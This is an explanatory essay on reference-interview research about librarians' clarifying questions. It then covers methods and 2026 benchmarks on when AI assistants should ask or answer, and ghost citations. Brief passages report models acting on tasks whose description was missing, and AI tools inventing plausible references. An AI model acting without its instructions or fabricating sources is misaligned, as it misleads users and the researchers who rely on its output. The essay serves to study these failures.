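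In chat, the librarian has only the patron's typed words to go on, and the service keeps a full record of what both sides wrote. A project led by Radford and Connaway randomly selected 850 chats, dated 2004 to 2006, from more than 650,000 on QuestionPoint, an international service shared by over a thousand libraries. The researchers excluded 258 that gave no chance to clarify, for instance when the patron never asked a question or the connection dropped. Librarians clarified the request in 436 of the remaining 592, or 74 percent.

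The 74 percent figure looks much better than the rate at the desk, but the researchers warned against comparing the two directly. Their description of the 592 chats is also unclear. In one place they say that each contained at least one clarification by the librarian or the patron. If so, they left out chats in which nobody clarified anything, and 74 percent is too high. Librarians clarified in 51 percent of all 850 chats, but that figure is too low because some of those chats contained no question.

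The follow-up question was no more common in chat than at the desk. Librarians asked some version of it in 219 of the 592 chats, or 37 percent, and the Western Ontario students had reported 35 to 37 percent in person. The researchers give a figure of 50 percent because they counted only the chats in which the librarian had clarified something. Librarians also preferred closed questions, which made up 67 percent of the 854 they asked; the other 33 percent were open. The researchers didn't record which kind came before the search and which came later, so we can't tell from these percentages whether librarians were making the mistake that King described.

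Patrons also volunteered information in 136 chats, mostly while the librarian was already searching. Some had seen a page the librarian sent and realized the search was going the wrong way. In one chat, a patron asked "if a 15 year old can start diving classes now." The librarian, a scuba diver, looked at several websites and reported that classes start somewhere between 12 and 16. The patron wrote back, "i don't want scuba diving classes I want driving classes," and later logged off. The researchers point out that asking "Do you mean scuba diving or sky diving?" would have exposed the typing error at once. This closed question would have worked even though both of its choices were wrong.

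For 134 of 180 ready reference questions, the researchers could determine both whether the librarian had clarified the request and whether the answer was correct. They conclude that clarifying improved accuracy considerably, and give the comparison as 73 percent against 21 percent. These figures are shares of the 98 correct answers, not accuracy rates. Of those answers, 73 percent came after the librarian had clarified the request, 21 percent came without clarification that the researchers thought necessary, and the other 5 percent were to questions that needed no clarification. Since librarians clarified most of the questions, most of the correct answers would have come after clarification even if it made no difference.

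Accuracy is the share of answers that were correct in each group, which can be worked out from the same counts:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian clarified | 72 | 24 | 75% |
| Librarian did not clarify | 26 | 12 | 68% |

The actual difference is about seven points. With so few questions, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than 40 percent of the time if clarifying had no effect. Leaving out the five correct answers to questions that needed no clarification lowers the second figure to about 64 percent, which is still too close to 75 percent to rule out chance. The chats are therefore consistent with either a moderate benefit from asking or no benefit.

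The comparison might understate the benefit, because librarians presumably ask more often when a request is confusing, and confusing requests are harder to answer. The count also includes only factual questions, where asking about the purpose should matter least.

Librarians in chat did far better than 55 percent. *Not Dead Yet!* (Radford and Connaway, 2013) compared the same 850 chats with 560 from 2010. The share of ready reference questions answered correctly, completely and with a citation rose from 78 to 90 percent. Real patrons had chosen to ask these questions in chat, and proxies with prepared questions might have been harder to satisfy.

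### What happened when librarians learned to ask

To show that asking helps, researchers have to change what librarians do and see whether the answers change. Maryland tried this on a large scale. *Improving Quality of Documents Reference Service* (Dyson, 1999) describes how the state's education department ran its first survey in 1983, with 40 questions in each of 60 library branches, half asked in person and half by phone. Correct answers were connected with basic communication, which individual librarians could control. They had no connection with the size of the collection, the number of staff, how busy the desk was or how long the librarian spent on the question.

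The department built a three-day workshop around the behaviors associated with correct answers. Staff took turns playing librarian, patron and observer, using questions that real patrons had asked. Afterwards, pairs of colleagues agreed to watch and coach each other at work, since the organizers expected people to forget much of what they had learned. More than 200 staff from 14 library systems took part. In a second survey of the same 60 branches, trained librarians answered 77 percent of questions correctly, compared with 60 percent for untrained librarians.

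Dyson says the analysis showed that the training caused the difference. The design is stronger than the earlier comparisons because it includes an untrained group and measurements from before and after the training. But she doesn't say that the trained libraries were chosen at random, and a library that sends its staff away for three days may have more committed managers. She mentions that supervisors at the best-performing library had strongly supported the new behaviors. The workshop also taught several behaviors together, so the survey can't show how much of the gain came from asking questions. Seventeen points is a large difference, though, and it didn't fade quickly. By the fourth survey, in 1994, the lowest-scoring library system in Maryland did better than the highest-scoring one had in 1983.

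For her doctorate at Western Ontario, Dewdney tested neutral questioning in a field experiment with 24 librarians at three Ontario public libraries. One group learned neutral questioning, another learned *microskills*, a set of listening and questioning techniques adapted from counseling, and a control group got no training. Dewdney recorded the librarians talking with 334 patrons before and after the training, and 236 patrons filled in a questionnaire about the answer and the librarian's behavior.

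The librarians who had learned neutral questioning used all the skills they had been taught more than before. Those who had learned microskills increased their use of only two, and the control group didn't change. Patrons rated the neutral questioning group's answers as significantly more helpful than those of either other group. These ratings are the most direct evidence that neutral questions are worth teaching, and they come from patrons with real needs. But patrons had rated everyone highly from the start, and the control group's ratings fell during the experiment, which could account for some of the gap. The ratings also don't measure whether the answers were accurate. Dewdney also had an interest in the result, since she and Dervin were recommending the technique at about the same time.

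An experiment on open and closed questions gave a weaker result. In *Variables of Search Interview Techniques as Antecedents of User Satisfaction*, Lawton and Auster had two search specialists interview people, nearly all of them education students, before searching a database for them. The specialists deliberately asked open questions in some interviews and closed questions in others, and talked as they normally would in the rest. The average satisfaction score was 19.6 with open questions, 18.4 in ordinary interviews and 17.4 with closed questions. The order fits textbook advice, but the experiment had only 71 usable scores, and chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in seven. The type of question made no difference to how much people said they had learned.

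Lawton and Auster also tested silence by asking the specialists to stretch their pauses to ten seconds, so that people would have time to say more. People learned significantly less in those interviews than in the others, and Lawton and Auster afterwards advised counting to three.

### How patrons feel about being questioned

There is little evidence that chat patrons are in too much of a hurry for an interview, as librarians have often assumed. Matthew Marsteller and Danianne Mizzy looked for negative reactions to clarifying questions in 270 chats at Carnegie Mellon University and found five, too few for their planned analysis of what set the unhappy patrons apart. Most patrons who were asked a question evidently didn't complain, though five may be an undercount because an irritated patron can close the window without saying anything.

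The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a chat service shared by Ontario's universities. In *Dissatisfaction in Chat Reference Users*, Logan, Barrett and Pagotto studied 473 chats from 2016 whose patrons had completed an exit survey. They included all 217 chats with at least one neutral or dissatisfied rating and a random sample of 256 with entirely satisfied ratings. They coded what the librarian did in each chat and used a statistical model to find which behaviors were associated with dissatisfaction, holding the others constant.

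Clarifying questions did. Their coefficient in the model was 0.679, which is a change in the logarithm of the odds, so the effect on the odds themselves is

$$e^{0.679} \approx 1.97.$$

The odds that a patron was less than satisfied were about twice as high when the librarian had asked a clarifying question. A professional tone, an expression of interest or empathy, and an ending both sides had agreed on were each associated with less dissatisfaction.

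Logan and colleagues suggest that patrons want librarians to understand them but don't want to spend time explaining, especially by typing. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that librarians ask more questions when a request is vague or difficult, and patrons with difficult requests are more likely to leave unhappy whatever the librarian does. The model didn't include question difficulty, so it can't separate the two explanations. Logan and colleagues call clarifying questions necessary, list them among the behaviors librarians can't avoid, and don't recommend asking fewer.

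The later Western Ontario visits, which included chat and email, suggested the opposite. Kirsti Nilsen found that library students were dissatisfied when the librarian skipped the interview or didn't follow up. Librarians skipped the interview in 80 percent of the virtual encounters. But these students knew what a reference interview should include and had made the visits to judge one. An undergraduate who wants an article before class may not notice that the librarian left anything out.

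Joan Durrance argued in 1989 that a patron's willingness to return to the same librarian was a better measure of a reference encounter than accuracy. Patrons usually can't check whether an answer is right, but they know whether they would ask that person again. In her research, students were more willing to return to librarians they rated highly for interviewing, working out the need and searching. They were most willing to return to librarians who had begun with an open question, though only 27 percent did. More began with a statement or a closed question.

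Carolyn Jardine used the same measure in a survey at the University at Albany's library and found that patrons' satisfaction depended on the librarian's behavior as well as the accuracy of the answer. Willingness to return is therefore a good measure of whether people will keep using a service but a poor measure of whether its answers are correct, since a friendly librarian who gives a wrong answer may score very well.

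Patrons and librarians can also disagree about the same conversation. Owens's *Comparison of Librarian and Patron Ratings of Synchronous Chat Interactions* compared patrons' ratings of 710 chats at two American universities with scores that Owens and a second librarian, Kat Brooks, gave the same chats under RUSA's guidelines. Patrons gave 86 percent of the chats the top rating, while the librarians put 56 percent in their highest band. In most of the eleven chats that patrons rated lowest, staff never replied, disappeared partway through, or didn't fully answer the question.

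In one of the 710 chats, a patron asked for a good book on educating young people about protesting. The librarian suggested that the library's main search engine might have some articles and doubted that there would be a recent book, but didn't ask whether the book had to be recent or what the patron wanted it for. The librarians who scored the chat gave it 4 points out of 12, the lowest possible score, while the patron gave it 4 out of 4. The patron may have needed only a pointer to the search engine. Or there may have been a good book from the 1960s that a single question would have turned up, in which case the patron couldn't have known to mark the librarian down for missing it.

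## When should an AI assistant ask instead of answering?

One more question from the librarian might have helped the patron who wanted a book about protesting. But a question takes time whether or not it helps, including when an AI assistant asks it. An assistant should therefore ask only when the reply is likely to improve the answer enough to justify the time.

### What a question is worth

Suppose a request could mean several things. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the user means reading $i$, and let $V(a,i)$ be how much answer $a$ is worth to a user who means $i$. An assistant that answers at once can do no better than pick the answer with the highest average value:

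$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_i p_i\,V(a,i).$$

If it asks first, it can choose a different answer for each reply $r$ that the user might give:

$$V_{\text{ask}} = \sum_r P(r)\,\max_a \sum_i P(i \mid r)\,V(a,i).$$

The assistant should ask when the benefit of asking rather than answering now, $V_{\text{ask}} - V_{\text{now}}$, is greater than the burden of asking, $c$. This burden includes the user's time, the interruption, and any privacy the user gives up by replying.

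For example, a user asks how long a football game lasts. The assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the user means American football, which has 60 minutes of play, and a 40 percent chance that they mean soccer, which has 90. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and a question costs 0.1. If the assistant answers at once for American football, the expected value is 0.6. If it asks which game the user means, it can then give the right answer in either case, so asking is worth

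$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 1 - 0.1 = 0.9.$$

The assistant should ask. But if it were 95 percent sure that the user meant American football, it should answer, because answering at once would be worth 0.95 and asking would still be worth 0.9.

Uncertainty alone isn't a reason to ask. If a user wants to know how many players a football team has on the field, the assistant may not know whether they mean soccer or American football, but the answer is eleven for both. Asking also doesn't help if the user's reply doesn't clarify the request. If only a fraction $q$ of users reply usefully, and the assistant uses its best guess for the rest, the gain from asking falls from 0.4 to $0.4q$. With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, a question is then worthwhile only if more than a quarter of users reply usefully.

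The harder problem is that the assistant has to know the possible readings. It can easily think to ask "American football or soccer?", but when Robert Taylor's patron asked for *Aviation Week*, nothing in the request suggested a company proposal. An assistant that considered only different issues of the magazine would have calculated that no question was worth asking. A neutral question such as "What would you like to use it for?" can reveal a reading the assistant hadn't considered, but its value is hard to estimate in advance because the assistant doesn't know what that reading might be.

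### Answering both readings, or stating an assumption

A librarian who guesses wrong may spend ten minutes searching and walk the patron to the wrong shelf. An AI assistant can write another answer in seconds, so it has two options that a librarian rarely has.

The assistant can answer both readings at once: "60 minutes of play in American football, 90 in soccer." If reading the extra words reduces the answer's value from 1 to 0.98, this is better than asking. It works best when there are few readings and the answers are short, unlike a cover letter, where the user might have to read four versions to find the one they meant.

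The assistant can also answer under a stated assumption and invite a correction: "Assuming you mean American football, it's 60 minutes. Let me know if you meant soccer." A clarifying question costs every user something, whereas only users who meant soccer have to send a correction. If a correction also costs 0.1, the expected value is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.96.$$

This calculation depends on users noticing that the assumption is wrong. If the assistant said only "60 minutes" and half of the soccer fans missed the mistake, the value would fall to 0.78, and asking would be better again.

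The choice between asking and guessing also depends on how easily a mistake can be undone. An assistant that acts for its user may send an email or spend money, and a correction afterwards comes too late. If a wrong guess does harm worth −1, a guess with a 60 percent chance of being right is worth only $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, while asking is still worth 0.9.

### Clarifying questions before chatbots

Researchers studied clarifying questions for search engines before ChatGPT existed. In *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019) described Qulac (short for "questions for lack of clarity"), which they believed was the first collection of clarifying questions for search. In one example, two people type only "dinosaur" but want completely different things. Their proposed system searches first and estimates how good its results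 are. If it isn't confident, it picks a question from a list of candidates, asks it, and searches again with the reply.

Qulac covers 198 search topics, divided into 762 more specific needs, with over 10,000 pairs of questions and answers written by paid online workers. When the researchers assumed that the system always chose the best question, asking a single question increased how often the top result was relevant by more than 170 percent. That is an upper limit, because a real system has to choose without knowing which question will help. Short and ambiguous queries gained the most.

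The case for asking was stronger in 2019 than it is now. The researchers had in mind a conversational system that could often return only one result, so a wrong guess left the user with nothing useful. A current language model can address several interpretations of a request in one paragraph. Deciding when to ask is still difficult, though. *A Survey of Conversational Search* (Mo, Mao and colleagues, 2024) names it as one of the main challenges of clarification, along with writing a good question.

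### Why ordinary training favors answering at once

As part of an assistant's training, raters usually read a conversation and rank several possible next replies, and developers train the model to produce replies like the ones the raters preferred. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this training discourages clarifying questions. The rater compares a complete answer with a clarifying question, without seeing how much the question would improve the next answer. The complete answer may also match what the rater assumed the request meant. In the paper's example, GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning of "football."

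Zhang and colleagues are speculating when they offer this explanation, but one of their results supports it. They used an existing scoring program, trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, to teach three models which clarifying questions were good. This training clearly helped one model and made little difference to the other two.

Their alternative scores a question by the answer it leads to. It works as follows:

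1. They start with a real search query for which different people have given different correct answers. Each answer stands for a user who understood the query in a particular way.
2. A model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. A second model plays each user. It knows which answer that user expects, and replies to each question accordingly.
4. The assistant reads the reply and gives its final answer.
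5. Each question gets a score equal to the share of simulated users who ended up with the answer they expected. The direct answer gets a score in the same way, and wins any tie.
6. Training then makes the higher-scoring replies more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

In the football example, suppose one user means American football and the other means soccer. The direct answer "60 minutes" satisfies one of the two and scores 0.5. Asking "American football or soccer?" can satisfy both and scores 1. Asking "Do you mean professional football?" would still leave the assistant guessing which sport the user meant, so it would probably score no better than the direct answer.

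This improved the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues measured them with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that were correct with the share of the expected answers it found. Llama 3, a small model from 2024, had an F1 of 24.8 when it always answered directly, 30.9 when it was trained to ask questions with the older scoring program, and 36.5 with the new method. The other two models improved by similar amounts.

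Some of that gain may come from the simulated users, who, unlike real users, already knew the answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer word for word, but a reply could still hint at it. Even on queries with only one correct answer, asking raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9. They conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the query is unambiguous, but hints from the simulated users may also explain the increase.

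A version that could choose between asking and answering was less impressive. With Llama 2, it asked about 56 percent of the time, and its choices matched human judgments of which queries were ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time. Asking at random at the same rate would have matched 52.1 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that a question about an ambiguous query is useful only if the model can use the reply, and their method did better by that standard. The method's scoring also barely penalizes asking, since a direct answer wins only when the two tie, so a question that helps one simulated user in a hundred still scores higher.

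### Looking several turns ahead

A method from Stanford and Microsoft puts a price on the user's time. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, cite Taylor's 1968 paper for the observation that people often start with an imprecise understanding of what they need. They score a reply $m_j$ by the average quality of the conversations that could follow it:

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{t^f}\left[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f \mid g)\right].$$

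Here $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, $t^f$ is one possible continuation, and $g$ is what the user wants to achieve. To get the average, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation several times, usually for a couple of turns. Each conversation then gets the score

$$R^* \approx R_{\text{ext}} - \min[\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\,1] + R_{\text{LLM}}.$$

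$R_{\text{ext}}$ measures how good the finished work is, for example whether a program passes its tests. The middle term penalizes length, counted in tokens (the pieces of text a model processes and generates), and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. A clarifying question makes the conversation longer, so it has to improve the work or the rating enough to outweigh the added penalty.

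One CollabLLM example shows why it helps to judge a reply by the turns that follow it. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes it immediately, but also converts everything to lowercase and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The CollabLLM model asks how the user wants to split the text and handle errors. A judge that looked only at the immediate reply preferred the ordinary model's code. A test for working code gave both replies zero, since one was wrong and the other was a question. The question scored clearly higher only when the scoring included the next few turns.

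Training this way made a small Llama model ask for clarification more often, including when it shouldn't. On a set of reading questions it hadn't been trained on, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones and 28 percent of the clear ones. GPT-4o, then a leading model, did so on 15 percent and 4 percent, respectively.

Newer methods try to teach models both when to ask and what to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that models fall back on generic, safe questions unless training rewards them for reducing uncertainty, so its method rewards them for the information each question brings in. The method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also grades how well each question draws out the missing fact. In its example, a user asks for an amount from a financial table that has different figures for 2018 and 2019,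 so the useful question is which year the user means. The method adds a bonus or penalty depending on whether the request was ambiguous and whether the model asked, but gives no bonus just for not asking when the request was clear.

### Do current models ask about the right things?

An assistant first has to notice that something is missing. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the description of a task with meaningless text and let models either ask about the task or take another action. GPT-5.6-Sol took another action in 81 percent of its responses in a simulated household, 95 percent in a simulated online shop, and 37 percent in a set of simulated science experiments. Some models' responses acknowledged that the task was missing but went ahead anyway. The models had access to what had happened earlier in each task, which might have hinted at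 the goal, but a person who had lost their instructions would probably ask for them.

Choosing what to ask about is a separate skill, and Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, found a way to measure it. They gave four models from this year 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. Each model got a request and some records, but another party, called the operator, held facts that weren't in either. For each hidden fact, optimization software calculated how much harm not knowing it could do:

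$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\,\text{without the fact}),\ \ell(x;\,\text{with the fact})\}.$$

The loss $\ell$ of a plan $x$ runs from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. The formula finds the plan whose worse case is least bad. If even that plan could go badly wrong, the fact is worth asking about. Unlike the football calculation, this doesn't require estimating how likely the fact is.

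A fact can sound important without changing the best plan. In one task, about blending ingredients for candy, the records have an outdated price for glucose syrup. The true price lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so asking about the price wouldn't change the plan. Tang and colleagues added such facts as decoys. In a task about giving people rides, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline affects the plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't.

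When the models had all the facts from the start, between 5 and 28 percent of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58 to 98 percent when they had to ask for the facts. One model hardly asked anything. The other three learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the decoys, so their questions were only slightly better than questions asked without considering the plan. Asking more didn't solve the problem. On the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four, asked about 11 questions per task and still learned only 37 percent of the facts that mattered.

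The rules of this test would also handicap a reference librarian. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so asking "any other constraints?" yields no information. Tang and colleagues had a good reason for this rule, since a model could otherwise collect every fact with one question. But people who schedule drivers would probably answer an open question, and librarians are taught to begin with one. The results show that models are poor at working out which specific facts matter, but they are weak evidence of how models would do in a normal conversation.

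The models did better after the operator rejected a plan. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss fell from 0.60 to 0.42 after up to two revisions, which suggests that answering first and accepting corrections can work if somebody checks the answer. But when 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions, 43 percent of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7 percent when a language model played the operator. Training methods that rely on simulated users, including those of Zhang and Wu, may therefore make clarification look easier than it is.

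The assistant also has to act on what it learns. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web tasks, such as ordering food or comparing travel options. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who put each task in their own words and could answer questions. On average, the models met 69 percent of the requirements when given the original instructions and 44 percent when given a simulated user's version.

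The models could ask up to five questions per run, but they asked only 609 in 3,330 runs, and only 24 percent of these were about a requirement the user had left out. Some of the others may have been sensible, such as checking before sending a message. When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the simulated users' requests fell slightly, from 43.4 to 42.1 percent.

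In 60 percent of the cases where a simulated user's version scored worse than the original, the model had acted on something the user told it and still got it wrong. Only 17 percent lost points entirely over things the user had never mentioned, which are the cases where a clarifying question could most obviously have helped. That share was 23 percent for the simulated older users and 6 percent for the simulated experts. Another 11 percent weren't really failures, because the user had asked the model to stop for review and the scoring program marked the task as unfinished.

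Tang and colleagues conclude that getting information is the main obstacle, while Li and colleagues put more weight on carrying out what the user has already said. They probably differ because Tang and colleagues' tests hid facts that could ruin a plan, whereas Li's simulated users mentioned most of what they wanted. An assistant that handles both kinds of request needs to tell them apart, and neither test suggests that current models do this well.

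### When reference librarians played the assistant

In *The Effects of System Initiative during Conversational Collaborative Search*, Avula, Choi and Arguello (2022) had trained reference librarians take the place of an AI search assistant called "Max." Twenty-seven pairs of undergraduates planned a summer of volunteering in Africa, a vacation in South America and a dinner party, with 15 minutes for each task. The pairs talked over Slack, a messaging program, and had to send requests to Max because they couldn't search the web themselves. One of three librarians played Max from another room, and the students knew Max was a librarian.

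Every pair worked with three versions of Max. The first could only reply to a request with a single web page. The second could also ask clarifying questions before sending the page. The third could ask questions and make suggestions, including unsolicited ones.

Clarifying questions made the work easier for students, who rated their effort about 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale than when Max could only send pages. They also exchanged about 15 fewer messages and used about two fewer web pages. But they didn't rate Max as significantly more useful, understanding or satisfying to deal with, and the researchers didn't score the quality of the final plans.

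Students reacted worse to suggestions. They found Max about 0.9 points more disruptive and felt about 0.7 points more frustrated than with the version that only sent pages, but they also considered more factors in making their choice. They thought they had covered less of what they needed than when Max only asked questions. The researchers suggest that the suggestions may have made them realize how much there was to consider. As with the patron who wanted a book on protesting, people's ratings may not show whether the librarian helped them do better.

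For *Why and When*, Avula, Choi and Arguello (2023) went through the chat with the librarian after each session and asked the reason for every question and suggestion. Sometimes the librarian wanted to know the purpose of a request. When a student asked for trips to Rio in December, the librarian replied, "What is this trip for?" The student answered "winter break," which was true but didn't give the purpose, so the librarian had to ask whether the trip was for a vacation.

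Librarians also asked about vague words. When one student wanted African countries with a "moderate" climate, the librarian asked what range of temperatures would suit them. In another session, a student asked how safe Karongwe was. The librarian searched first, found that Karongwe was a game reserve, where crime rates didn't seem relevant, and then asked what the student meant by "safe." An AI assistant with search can also use what it finds to decide what to ask, and because it searches quickly, it has less reason to ask before searching.

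The librarians often asked immediately after a request, when they had the students' attention, because they didn't want to waste time on a search that was likely to miss. They were more willing to interrupt if the students had fallen silent or seemed stuck, if a search was taking a long time, or if they had found something that could change the plan. When one pair was discussing how busy Argentina would be around Christmas, the librarian broke in to say that the busiest months for tourism were January, May and November. These judgments resemble the rule for asking, with the cost $c$ rising and falling during the conversation. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz had proposed that software similarly weigh the costs and benefits of interrupting against its uncertainty about what the user is doing.

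The experiment included only three librarians, all from one university, so it can't show what librarians in general would do. Guessing was also unusually risky because Max could send only one web page per request and couldn't add a second in case the first was wrong.

### An AI system that conducts the interview

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) borrows from reference librarians more directly. It aims to help people design their own feeds for the social network Bluesky, where users can choose the rules that decide which posts they see. People often ask for something like "funny posts" and then don't enjoy what they get. The paper compares this problem with Taylor's four levels of need and Nicholas Belkin's anomalous states of knowledge, and cites the reference interview as librarians' solution.

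Their AI interviewer first asks what the feed is for, then about topics, and finally about the qualities that would make a post welcome or unwelcome, such as how much sarcasm is acceptable. The opening question about purpose is close to a neutral question. Later, the interviewer suggests possibilities and gives examples, because people may not think of a problem until they see a post that has it.

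In an experiment with 400 people, everyone first wrote a description of the feed they wanted. Half of the experiment then tested the interview. In the other half, people revised their descriptions on their own, with instructions similar to the interviewer's. Of those interviewed, 48 percent preferred the resulting feed to their first one, 29 percent preferred the first, and 23 percent had no preference. Without the interviewer, preferences were split almost evenly. This suggests that the questions made the difference, not just the chance to think again.

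The interview helped most when people's first descriptions had left out their particular tastes, as one would expect from reference interviews, but nearly three in ten people liked their feed less after the interview. Because a feed is good if its owner likes it, the experiment can't show that an interview would make answers more accurate.

### Do users mind being asked?

In the Ontario chat study described earlier, patrons were more likely to be dissatisfied when the librarian had asked a clarifying question, though the difficulty of those requests could explain this. If people dislike clarifying questions from a librarian, they might dislike them even more from an AI assistant that they expected to save them time.

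The experiments with AI systems don't support this, at least for longer tasks. Popowski and colleagues found no significant increase in mental effort or frustration from their interview. Wu and colleagues had 201 paid online workers write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants: an ordinary Llama model, the same model told to ask questions, or the CollabLLM version. People were 17.6 percent more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the other assistants and finished 10.4 percent sooner than with the ordinary model. One participant liked that CollabLLM made you "think of things you never thought of."

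The model that simply had instructions to ask did worse. CollabLLM's users finished 15.6 percent sooner than its users, which means that instructions to ask made people about 6 percent slower than they were with the ordinary model:

$$\frac{1 - 0.104}{1 - 0.156} \approx 1.06.$$

One user complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over." Someone using CollabLLM similarly complained about having to repeat information they had already given. Students made a few such complaints about the librarians, too. One said that Max took a long time to send a helpful link "because they asked too many questions." But each version in which Max could ask questions received only two such comments, compared with nine that praised Max for helping to narrow down the search.

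People seem to object mainly to questions that are repetitive, slow or unnecessary. An assistant can avoid some of these by rereading the conversation before it asks, which is easier for software than for a librarian serving a line of patrons.

However, all of these people had agreed to take part in a study, and most were being paid for their time. Wu and colleagues required at least eight turns of conversation, so nobody could leave after one answer. Someone asking a quick question on their phone may be much less patient, so a provisional answer followed by a question may work better for them than a question alone. They can use the answer without replying, or correct it if they meant soccer.

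## Where do nonexistent sources come from, and how common are they?

A *ghost citation* is a citation to a work that doesn't exist, whether a person or an AI produced it. Ghost citations are much harder to notice than an answer to the wrong question, and thousands have made it past authors, reviewers and editors into published research. AI has made them more common, but people were producing and copying them long before ChatGPT.

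### Ghost citations before AI

Researchers often copy references from one another's papers without looking up the work itself. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, estimated how often by studying misprints. One celebrated physics paper had about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, though, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed that anyone who repeated an earlier misprint had copied the reference, and that the 45 people who introduced a new one had looked at the paper or another trusted source. The share of people who had looked is then the number of different misprints, $D$, divided by the total number, $T$:

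$$\frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23.$$

A fuller model, in which people who copy can also add misprints, gave 22 percent. Both figures are rough. Simkin and Roychowdhury put the chance of accidentally repeating someone's error in a four-digit page number at 1 in 10,000, but there are only 36 ways to get one digit wrong, so some of the repeats may be coincidences. Still, coincidence is a poor explanation for the same misprint appearing 78 times. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* later applied the method to twelve well-known papers and concluded that people copy 70 to 90 percent of citations from other reference lists.

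A copied reference usually leads to a real work, but people can also copy a reference to a work that doesn't exist. The publisher Elsevier's instructions to authors used an invented paper, "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, to show how to format a reference. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, found nearly 400 papers that cited it. Nearly 90 percent of these were conference papers, most of them in a series that Elsevier published. This probably happened because conference organizers gave authors a template laid out like a finished paper, with the example at the end, and some authors forgot to delete it.

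This doesn't explain every case. Anne-Wil Harzing could read 12 of the 20 most cited papers in the group, and eight of those 12 cited the invented article to support an unrelated statement. She suspects that numbered references made the error hard to spot and that faulty typesetting software may have contributed. By November 2020, Google Scholar listed 1,180 citations of the article, according to Books We Read (2020), a blog at Rutgers University.

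Ordinary software can spread errors too. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found 16 papers that gave the same wrong title for AugMix, a real machine-learning paper. The "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, returns that wrong title, so the 16 papers' authors may have trusted the button.

*Education report calling for ethical AI use contains over 15 fake sources* describes a reference in a Canadian education report that reportedly matches an example in a University of Victoria style guide. The guide's first page warns that "Many citations in this guide are fictitious." A person or a chatbot could have copied the example into the report.

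### How AI produces and spreads them

An assistant without search can put real names and journals into a false reference, like the one that sent an AskAway patron looking in the *Journal of African American Studies*. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), examines a more elaborate example. It credits the psychologist J. L. Schleider and two co-authors with a 2022 article on single-session mental health treatment in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider has published on that topic and with both co-authors. The DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give an article, begins like the journal's real ones but leads nowhere. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells software for checking references, calls such references "Frankenstein" citations.

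An author can also end up with bad references without asking an AI tool for sources. If the author asks it to format a reference list, it might reword titles, change DOIs or add works that don't exist.

Sometimes only part of the reference is false. In early 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac got an alert that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of his 2021 *preprint*, a paper posted online before a journal has reviewed it. But the reference named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI didn't lead to his preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said the reference was a corrupted version of a suggestion from an AI model and had slipped in during drafting.

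Search can help prevent nonexistent citations by letting the assistant take a source's details from a real page. The librarian Aaron Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains that this often works in specialized research tools because they search a known collection of papers. In one design, the model writes only an identification number for each source, and ordinary software looks up the number and fills in the author and title. An assistant that searches the open web is more likely to cite works that don't exist, because some pages there cite them and the assistant may take such a page as evidence that the work is real.

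Google Scholar can make a nonexistent source look real. It collects papers, extracts their references, and tries to match each one to a work it already lists. When it can't, it may create an entry labeled "CITATION," using only what the reference lists provide. This is reasonable because the missing work may be a real book that exists only in print. But a nonexistent work can also get an entry with a citation count, and then it looks like a real paper that isn't online. *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, by Han, Manoharan and colleagues, reports references that couldn't be verified in 69 of more than 3,200 papers on AI in education and related fields. It warns that a researcher may take such an entry as proof that a paper exists when it shows only that somebody has cited it.

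Two other large indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, don't appear to create entries for works they can't match. But they can mistakenly match a ghost citation to a real paper with a similar title, which adds to that paper's citation count.

### The case of "Education governance and datafication"

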